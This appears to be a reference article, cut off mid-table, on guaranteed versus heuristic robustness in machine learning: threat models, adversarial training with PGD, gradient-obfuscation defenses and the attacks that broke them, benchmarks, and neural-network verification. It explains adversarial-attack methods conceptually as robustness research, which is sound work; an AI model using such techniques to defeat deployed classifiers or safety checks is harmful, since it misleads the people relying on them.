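# Guaranteed bounds and heuristic defenses in AI safety

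## What counts as a guarantee and what counts as a heuristic

In AI safety, a guarantee (or guaranteed bound) is a proved limit on a system's failures. If its stated assumptions hold, the limit applies to every attack or input they cover. A heuristic defense has no proved limit on its failures, and people trust it because tests and experience support it. For example, a spam filter that has held up through a year of attacks is a heuristic defense. There could still be a narrow guarantee about that filter, such as a proof that no swap of three words in one particular message can change how the filter classifies it.

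Many protections in use are heuristic. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, contrasts machine learning with cryptography, where researchers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions. Widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and developers adopt many mitigations because they appear to work in practice.

Researchers have distinguished guarantees from heuristics most precisely for image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class such as "cat" or "truck". Most of the vocabulary comes from that research.

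### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. In 2013, two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently found an effective way to make them for neural networks. The attacker computes how the network's score responds to each pixel, then shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. The altered picture can look the same to a person even though the network puts it in a different class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. One standard network in their experiments classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker could alter them slightly.

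A threat model states what an attacker may change and how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows everything about the model and its defenses, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. The paper recommends assuming full knowledge, because a defense that survives a white-box attacker also survives a black-box one, but not necessarily the reverse. For language models, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the amount of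 computation an attack requires.

No defense would work against an attacker without limits, who could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck or rewrite the network's weights. Limits on the attacker also make a claim of robustness falsifiable, because a successful attack within the stated threat model refutes it. A successful attack outside the threat model may show that the defense has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

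### Measuring the size of a change

For images, the usual limit on an attacker is a maximum distance between the original and the altered picture. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes one value by 0.03 and another by 0.04 and leaves the rest alone, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.04 and the ℓ2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

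Limits on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance can allow very different changes to an image. The most common limit on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, about 0.031, which lets an attacker change every color value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Changing all 3,072 values by the full amount produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 would rule out that change but let the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. A robustness figure therefore means little without the distance and radius used to measure it.

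Both are ℓp distances, and no ℓp distance measures what people see. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a ball of nearby pictures is a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity, and that it is useful because it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

### The three parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has a property, a set of assumptions and a strength. For example, a certificate is a proof that, for one input, no change within the threat model alters the model's output. For a classifier F and an original picture x, this means that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The property is that the class stays the same. The assumptions are that the change is no larger than ε in the chosen distance and that the deployed network is the one in the proof. The strength is either certainty or a stated probability. *Is Certifying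 ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) sorts the available methods by strength. Deterministic methods never certify a picture wrongly, whereas methods that rely on random sampling may do so with some small probability.

Much more ambitious proposals have the same structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems that would carry a quantitative safety guarantee built from a safety specification (the property), a world model of the system's surroundings (the assumptions), and a verifier that connects them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification, the strictest kind of proof, with a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", which means the guarantee applies only when those assumptions hold.

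Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network classifies a picture of a cat as a truck, the certificate establishes only that it will classify every nearby picture as a truck too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a given radius.

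Brau and colleagues also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network trained on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training, can be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. With a simple linear classifier, anyone can calculate exactly how far an input lies from the decision boundary, but that distance may be so small that a tiny change to the input alters the classification. A heuristic defense can therefore protect better than a guaranteed one, but it provides no limit that people can rely on against new attacks.

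### Worst case and average case

Worst-case guarantees cover every input an attacker could choose, while average-case guarantees bound only how often failures occur on inputs drawn at random from some distribution. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so they will probably not be able to tell the system from one that never fails. An attacker does not sample at random and may find the failure in minutes.

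Conformal prediction, a method that returns sets of possible answers, gives average-case guarantees of coverage. Testers can also derive average-case bounds from the number of failures they count in red-teaming. Both guarantees depend on future cases resembling those already seen, an assumption that an opponent who picks the inputs can deliberately break.

Worst-case guarantees are not always the better choice. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) compares worst-case and average-case methods for measuring how much a model can change before an explanation of one of its decisions stops being valid. The worst-case method rejects a given amount of change if even one possible version of the changed model breaks the explanation. The average-case method, which samples versions, tolerated larger changes in every instance. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*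 (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues compromise between the two approaches by training classifiers to withstand most input changes rather than all, which takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. This may be enough when the changes come from sensor noise or weather, but it offers weak protection against someone who profits from the failure, because an attacker will look for the changes that the classifier can't withstand.

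Certified accuracy combines a worst-case claim about each test image, covering all allowed changes to it, with an average over the test set. The average carries over to new images only if they resemble the test set. The worst-case claim can also be uncertain, because a method based on random sampling can cover every attack within a radius and still have a small chance of issuing a false certificate.

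### Enclosing the true value from two sides

Researchers want to know a model's true robust accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed change. They can't measure this by trying every change. If each of a picture's 3,072 color values can move up to 8 steps in either direction, the picture has up to 17 to the power 3,072 variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers instead use attacks to find an upper bound on true robust accuracy and proofs to find a lower bound.

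Suppose an attack breaks 45 of 100 test images, counting any that the model misclassifies without any change. Each successful attack is a counterexample that anyone can check, so at most 55 images can be robust. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, then certifies 40 of the correctly classified images as safe. True robust accuracy on this set is therefore between 40% and 55%. The remaining 15 images are undecided because the attack found no counterexample and the verifier found no proof.

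| Result for the image | Images | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 45 | Not robust |
| Verifier finds a proof | 40 | Robust within the threat model |
| Neither succeeds | 15 | Undecided |

Neither failure is strong evidence, because the attack may have missed a weakness that a better attack would find, and the verifier may have used approximations too coarse to prove something true. If a stronger attack breaks 6 of the 15, the ceiling drops to 49%, and if a stronger verifier certifies another 5, the floor rises to 45%. Better attacks and verifiers can only narrow the interval. The 55% in this example is empirical robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under the strongest attacks tried. A developer who reports only this figure is reporting the highest number consistent with the evidence.

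Both errors occur in practice. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes an exact verifier that found adversarial examples within the allowed distance that a strong standard attack had missed. *RobustBench* (2020), which ranks defenses, left proofs out of its benchmark because certified robustness is often far below true robustness, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

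The width of the interval depends heavily on the verifier. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ2 limit of 32/255, about 0.125. The attack left 63.5% of images correctly classified. A fast older verifier certified 0.5% of images, at about 2.5 seconds per image, while the new method certified 49%, at about 49 seconds per image. The older verifier therefore placed the network's robust accuracy between 0.5% and 63.5%, and the new one narrowed that range to between 49% and 63.5%. On a handwritten-digit network trained to be less sensitive to small changes, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack were both 84.5%, leaving no image undecided.

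The annual competition for such tools uses the same three results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The penalty is steep because someone may act on a false proof, which makes it worse than no proof.

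### Four tests and three outcomes

A theorem can be valid without protecting anyone in practice. A guarantee's usefulness depends on whether its assumptions hold in use, whether the bound is tight, what trade-offs it requires, and whether the guaranteed property covers the harm that people care about.

The assumptions behind a guarantee can fail when it is implemented in software. Most proofs about networks assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Brau and colleagues recount a case in which the theorem was sound but researchers exploited flaws in the certifier's published code. The certifier declared a digit classifier robust on 98.42% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for more images than the certificates allowed.

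A bound is tight if it is close to the true value, loose if it is far from it, and vacuous if it rules out nothing of interest. The 84.5% that Chiu and colleagues certified for the digit network is tight. The older verifier's 0.5% on the CIFAR-10 network is close to vacuous, so it does not show that the network was fragile.

A guarantee can require more computing time, reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, or restrict how engineers may build the system. Verification that always reaches a definite answer is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Sampling-based certificates avoid that obstacle but need so many runs of the model that, as Mangal and colleagues note, researchers typically evaluate them on only 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large photo collection.

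Mathematics cannot settle the question about harm. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake sites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. Such edits can change many pixels by a lot, so a certificate for small ℓ2 changes would not cover them. Carlini and colleagues accept that ℓp limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

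In practice, a guarantee may replace the heuristic, so that the people responsible for a system base their safety claim on the bound. It may be used alongside the heuristic, covering one part of the risk while tests and monitoring cover the rest. Or it may stay in research, with theorems and benchmark results but no product that depends on them. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defenses for classifiers were close to this last case, since practitioners were deploying models they knew to be vulnerable and few had adopted the certified alternatives. *The Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that existing methods could not yet support strong assurances about the behavior of the most capable AI systems.

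## Adversarial training and testing by attack

Adversarial training is the most successful heuristic defense for image classifiers. Developers attack the network during training with pictures altered to fool it, and teach it to classify those pictures correctly. They then attack the finished network to test how well this worked. Both the defense and the evidence for it therefore depend on the quality of the attacks.

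### One training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. In ordinary training, the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on a picture x whose correct class is y, and the developer looks for weights that make the average loss small. In adversarial training, the loss has to stay small even after an attacker has added the most damaging allowed change δ to each picture:

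min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, such as those within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The inner maximization attacks the network, and the outer minimization trains the network against that attack. A low enough true maximum for a picture would be a certificate that no allowed change could make the network misclassify it.

Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network fast enough to train with it. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters a picture a little at a time in the direction that raises the loss:

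xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each color value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of size 2, on a scale of 0 to 255, and allowed each value to change by up to 8 in total. Suppose a color value is 100, so its allowed range is 92 to 108, and the random starting point is 97. If the loss keeps rising with the value, the attack moves it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. The attack changes all 3,072 values in this way at once. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, and the next attack targets the updated network.

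Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, gives some support for this procedure. It implies that adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the worst-case picture also lowers the worst-case loss, if the loss function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for these networks, but in their experiments the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

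### Why training minimizes only a lower bound

PGD finds one damaging change, which may not be the worst. The loss it reaches can't exceed the true maximum, so adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. If PGD finds a change with a loss of 2 while another allowed change has a loss of 5, training may reduce the first loss to 1 and leave the second at 5.

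Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a weaker attack that takes a single large step. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of pictures this attack produced, but PGD still defeated them.

To check whether PGD had a similar blind spot, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they accepted that isolated worse points might exist. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the lower bound is often close to the true value. Still, the accuracy of one of their handwritten-digit networks fell from 93.2% against a single 40-step run of PGD to 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps.

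Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same type of network reached 95.2% on ordinary images, but networks trained that way have almost no robustness to attack.

### Defenses that passed their own tests

Many other defenses from this period looked better than adversarial training until someone attacked them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine lacked proofs, but their developers had argued that they would withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprive the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks such as PGD then fail because they use the gradient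 to find those examples.

The researchers found a way around each form of the problem:

- Some defenses clean up the picture with an operation that has no usable gradient. The attacker runs the whole defense as usual, but calculates the gradient as if the cleaning step had left the picture unchanged.
- Some defenses alter the picture or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
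- Some defenses pass the picture through a long loop of computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

These attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Without any added adversarial training, the six had between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. The adversarially trained network from Mądry's group still had 47%.

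Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a weak test. For example, a black-box attack might beat a white-box attack, or an attacker who can change the picture without limit might sometimes fail. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the problem lies with the gradient.

Testing then improved, and by 2020 nearly all new defenses came with results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the defenses they chose from major conferences, using only known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had the attack maximize a quantity that didn't correspond to success, so it could have failed even if it found the maximum.

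One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then cause large jumps in the network's output, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained network with this defense to 0.16% accuracy. They also found that several defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They think adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own analysis.

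### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a strong minimum test that didn't depend on the developer's skill. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and one, Square Attack, alters square patches at random and needs no gradient. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to the variety of its attacks, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that the attacks have converged.

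The RobustBench leaderboard runs AutoAttack on published models. It generally excludes defenses that use randomness or an optimization loop, since these often just make gradient attacks harder, but makes an exception for defenses with proved guarantees. It also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, so that developers don't tune their defenses to AutoAttack. The leaderboard therefore ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

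The model in first place comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench as of April 2026, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (7.9/255 for k-winners-take-all):

| Model | Ordinary images | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
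| The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AutoAttack alone is enough to expose some defenses, such as Jacobian regularization (ICLR 2020), which has almost no robustness at this radius. In other cases, AutoAttack overestimates robustness. MeanSparse, an addition to a trained network that flattens small variations in its internal features, seemed to set a new record with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. When researchers applied the 2018 technique for defenses without a usable gradient, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. RobustBench lists a similar drop, from 44.78% to 42.25%, on CIFAR-100,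 a harder collection with 100 classes.

Such gaps are rare. Only four of the 98 defenses on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are more than one percentage point less accurate under the best known attack than under AutoAttack, and more than 80 have the same accuracy under both. This is encouraging, although identical figures may also mean that nobody has designed an attack for that model.

### The current record and its predicted limit

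Bartoldson and colleagues got their result mainly through scale. They trained a large network on 300 million unique generated images mixed with real CIFAR-10 images, and the training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. No better result has appeared since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the model first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026, and in October Brau and colleagues still described it as the empirical state of the art.

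The paper also predicts how much further scale could go. The researchers trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect generated data, one of these formulas becomes

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains however much anyone spends. The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any network they trained and assumes that methods don't improve, so it is better evidence that scale alone is a poor route to 90% than that 90% is out of reach.

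A limit below 100% could have resulted from a flaw in the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence, and the three people also classified the originals. Average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming people would classify all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

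The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some had no recognizable object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, because the attack had made a horse, for example, look more like another animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

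Three people from one research team are a small sample, and the attack had targeted the network, not them. The match between 90.46% and the plateau may be partly luck. But the invalid images show that a perfect score on this benchmark is not a sensible goal, because a network would have to keep labeling a picture a horse after it had stopped looking like one.

### How far to trust attack-based evidence

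Evidence from attacks is much better than it was in 2018. The network from Mądry's group had 45.8% accuracy in its developers' own test, and RobustBench still lists it at 44.04% after years of stronger attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) gives a reason to think the protection is real. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues distinguish attacks that exploit a quirk of one trained network from attacks that alter features the network uses to recognize objects. They identified quirks by checking whether an attack also affected four copies of the network trained from different random starts. Adversarially trained networks resisted the quirk-based attacks well, but failed once the attacker could make changes large enough to alter the useful features, at around 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

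A network can be robust on average and still be very vulnerable on some inputs. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, chosen because they seemed easy to attack. After adversarial training, they took the images whose wrong labels the network had learned and tried to restore the original class with a change of at most 8/255. They succeeded for 91.1% of these "canaries", while an ordinary attack on test images succeeded 36.8% of the time. Three variants of adversarial training had robust accuracies between 49.8% and 52.7%, but the attack's success rate on canaries ranged from 64.3% to 91.1%.

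The canaries were mislabeled and the attack pushed them back toward their true class, so the 91.1% is not an estimate of failures in normal use. It does show that networks with similar scores can differ greatly in their weakest regions. Jung and Szyller ran the same audit on two certified defenses and found no successful attack within a certified radius.

Automated tools can catch some bad tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that checks for signs of hidden gradients, such as a large difference between white-box and black-box results, before it reports a score. It also measures changes using several distance metrics, which exposed failures that a single metric had missed. An expert still has to design the attack that determines whether a flagged result is valid.

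Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, question the use of empirical evidence in safety-critical settings such as medicine, because a new attack may defeat a defense that withstood earlier ones. They propose an attack that trains a small copy of a black-box model, attacks the copy, and narrows the search after each failure. They prove that, under stated assumptions about the copy, the attack will find an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. A regulator could use such a method to show that a model is not robust, but not to show that it is.

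### The case for adversarial training

Developers can apply adversarial training to ordinary network designs, and the finished network runs as fast as any other. Chistyakova and Pautov expect the drawbacks of certified methods to lead many developers to look for alternatives. RobustBench lists only one entry on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard as verifiably robust. That entry has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

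Adversarial training keeps much more accuracy than that, but still loses some. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 averaged 93.65% on ordinary images, about 6 points below the best ordinary model. Across all 98 models in that category, the average gap was 12 points, or 7.6 between networks of the same or similar design. The gap between the ten most robust models and the best ordinary model was larger on harder datasets, at 13 points on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

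The claim that adversarial training scales also needs qualifying. People have trained robust networks on ImageNet, but each training step takes several times as much computation as usual. With the ten-step attack now common on CIFAR-10, a step takes nine times the computation of an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that the method scales poorly with model size and doesn't transfer between threat models. It concludes that no defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

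The strongest argument for adversarial training may be that developers can correct it. When PGD defeated networks trained on single-step attacks, developers could train on PGD instead, and they can replace PGD if a better attack appears. But someone has to discover that attack first, and that person may be hostile to the developer.

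## Proving robustness by propagating bounds through a network

A verifier calculates limits on a network's outputs that hold for every allowed change to the input, whereas an attack searches for one change that makes the network fail. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so for a picture of a cat, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the cat score's lead over each other score. If every bound is above zero, the calculation is a certificate that no allowed change can make the network misclassify the picture.

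These bounds are always valid, but they may be too loose to prove robustness. Much of the research on verifiers is about tightening them without using too much computation.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation of the common methods. It replaces every number in the network with an interval from its lowest to its highest possible value, and passes the intervals from layer to layer.

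A typical layer first multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b. IBP describes each interval by its center μ and radius r, and calculates

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. Each unit in the layer then applies an activation function, most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP only has to apply it to the two ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, according to De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*.

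Suppose an input x between 0.4 and 0.6 feeds two identical ReLU units, h₁ and h₂. The network's output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, and the property to prove is that y is always positive. IBP proceeds as follows:

1. The input has center 0.5 and radius 0.1.
2. Both units receive the interval [0.4, 0.6]. All of it is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged.
3. The center of the output is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1. Its radius is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, because radii add even when the units are subtracted.
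4. The output interval is [−0.1, 0.3].

The two units always have the same value, so the true output is always 0.1. IBP's interval is correct because it contains 0.1, but it doesn't prove that y is positive. The lower end of −0.1 would require h₁ to be 0.4 while h₂ is 0.6, which no input can produce.

The same error occurs at every layer, so the intervals can grow enormously in deep networks. De Palma and colleagues calculated a training loss from the intervals of untrained networks, and the loss was more than 10¹⁰ times larger for an 18-layer network than for networks with five or seven layers.

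### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation avoids much of this error by describing each unit with two straight-line functions of the input, one that is never above the unit's value and one that is never below it. In the example, x is always positive, so both lines for each unit are exact, giving h₁ = x and h₂ = x. Substituting these gives y = x − x + 0.1 = 0.1, which proves the property. The terms cancel because both formulas use the same x.

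The lines stop being exact when the input to a ReLU unit can be either negative or positive. Researchers call such a unit unstable. Suppose x can now lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.6. The graph of ReLU bends at zero, so no single line matches it. The best upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1:

αx ≤ h ≤ 0.75x + 0.15

The smallest possible output combines the lower line for h₁ with the upper line for h₂:

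y ≥ αx − (0.75x + 0.15) + 0.1 = (α − 0.75)x − 0.05

A slope of 1 gives a lower limit of −0.10, and a slope of 0.75 gives −0.05. Both are much tighter than the −0.5 that IBP would give, but neither proves that y is positive.

The choice of slope matters even more in a large network, where each unit's limits affect all the layers after it. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition in 2025 and 2026, improves the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that attackers use to raise a network's loss.

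### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by dividing the problem into cases. In the example, the natural place to divide is the bend at zero. If x is between −0.2 and 0, both units output 0, so y = 0.1. If x is between 0 and 0.6, both units output x, and y is again 0.1. The property holds in both cases, so it holds for the whole range.

A verifier first calculates bounds for the whole problem. If they are too loose, it splits the problem at an unstable unit or divides the range of an input. It calculates new bounds for each part, sets aside the parts it has proved, and splits the others again. Once a part contains no unstable units, the network is linear there and the verifier can find the exact worst case. This method is complete because, given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample. IBP and linear relaxation are incomplete when used alone, because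 they may end without an answer.

The main obstacle is the number of cases. Thirty unstable units can be on or off in more than a billion combinations, and image classifiers have thousands of units. Verifiers therefore depend on good bounds early in the search, which let them settle many combinations at once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN that tightens the bounds during splitting and discards regions already proved safe. This addition cut the running time by more than half in checks that a controller would keep a system stable.

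The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, tries linear relaxation with adjustable slopes, and stops if neither works. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties on the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On a set of CIFAR-100 images, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The CIFAR-100 result somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the organizers of that test had removed the images that basic linear relaxation could handle.

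### Why exact verification is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as De Palma and colleagues recount. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. If a verifier could always answer in time that grew no faster than some fixed power of the network's size (polynomial time), P would equal NP.

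One of the competition's tests turns 3-SAT problems, which ask whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, into questions about ReLU networks. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "A or B or not C" can become the unit ReLU(C − A − B), which outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other units exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The network then has an input that produces the required output if and only if the original problem has a solution. The network needs only c + 2v hidden units for v variables and c conditions.

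Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a stronger reason for pessimism about exact verification. It held that 3-SAT requires exponential time in the worst case, and since 3-SAT problems translate into networks of similar size, exact verification would require exponential time too. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, but the NP-completeness result still holds and P versus NP remains open. The refutation also doesn't provide a faster practical verifier.

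### Training networks for certification

A verifier's success depends heavily on how the network was trained. Certified training teaches a network to classify pictures correctly while keeping the calculated limits narrow. It relies on the following relationship:

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from intervals

Adversarial training reduces only the loss on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds, and the true worst-case loss may be higher. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The interval loss is one such bound, calculated from lower bounds on the correct class's lead over each other class, which are computed by interval bound propagation (IBP).

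In practice, training with loose intervals (IBP) gives better results than training with linear relaxations, even though the relaxations give tighter bounds that are closer to the true worst case. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier research. The first is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimize. For example, a verifier may choose a slope of 0 or 1 for a lower line depending on which side of zero has the wider range, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the loss jump. The second is that IBP training changes the network so that the intervals lose less precision as they pass through the layers.

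Developers therefore tend to use loose limits during training and tight ones afterwards. Training only with intervals restricts the network too much and costs a lot of accuracy, so recent methods combine the interval loss with an attack loss:

loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

Here α is the weight of the interval loss, not a slope. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the combined loss can be smaller than the true worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a separate verifier produces the certificates after training.

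### What AD-CERT gains and loses

In June 2026, Melis and colleagues published AD-CERT, which changes the attack half of this formula. They first train a "teacher" network with adversarial training. They then train a "student" of the same design to give attacked pictures the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, while the interval loss keeps the student's bounds narrow.

The teacher's probabilities are meant to make training smoother. Ordinary adversarial training rewards a larger lead for the correct class, however large the lead already is. By contrast, if the teacher gives "cat" nine times the probability of "truck", the student's target is a fixed lead of ln 9, or about 2.2, in the scores it converts into probabilities.

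To certify a student, the researchers first discarded the pictures it misclassified and those that AutoAttack could break. On the rest they tried IBP, linear relaxation, optimized slopes and branch-and-bound, in that order, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The table compares the teachers and students, with all changes measured by ℓ∞ distance. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet.

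| Dataset and radius | Teacher: ordinary images | Teacher: under attack | Student: ordinary images | Student: under attack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
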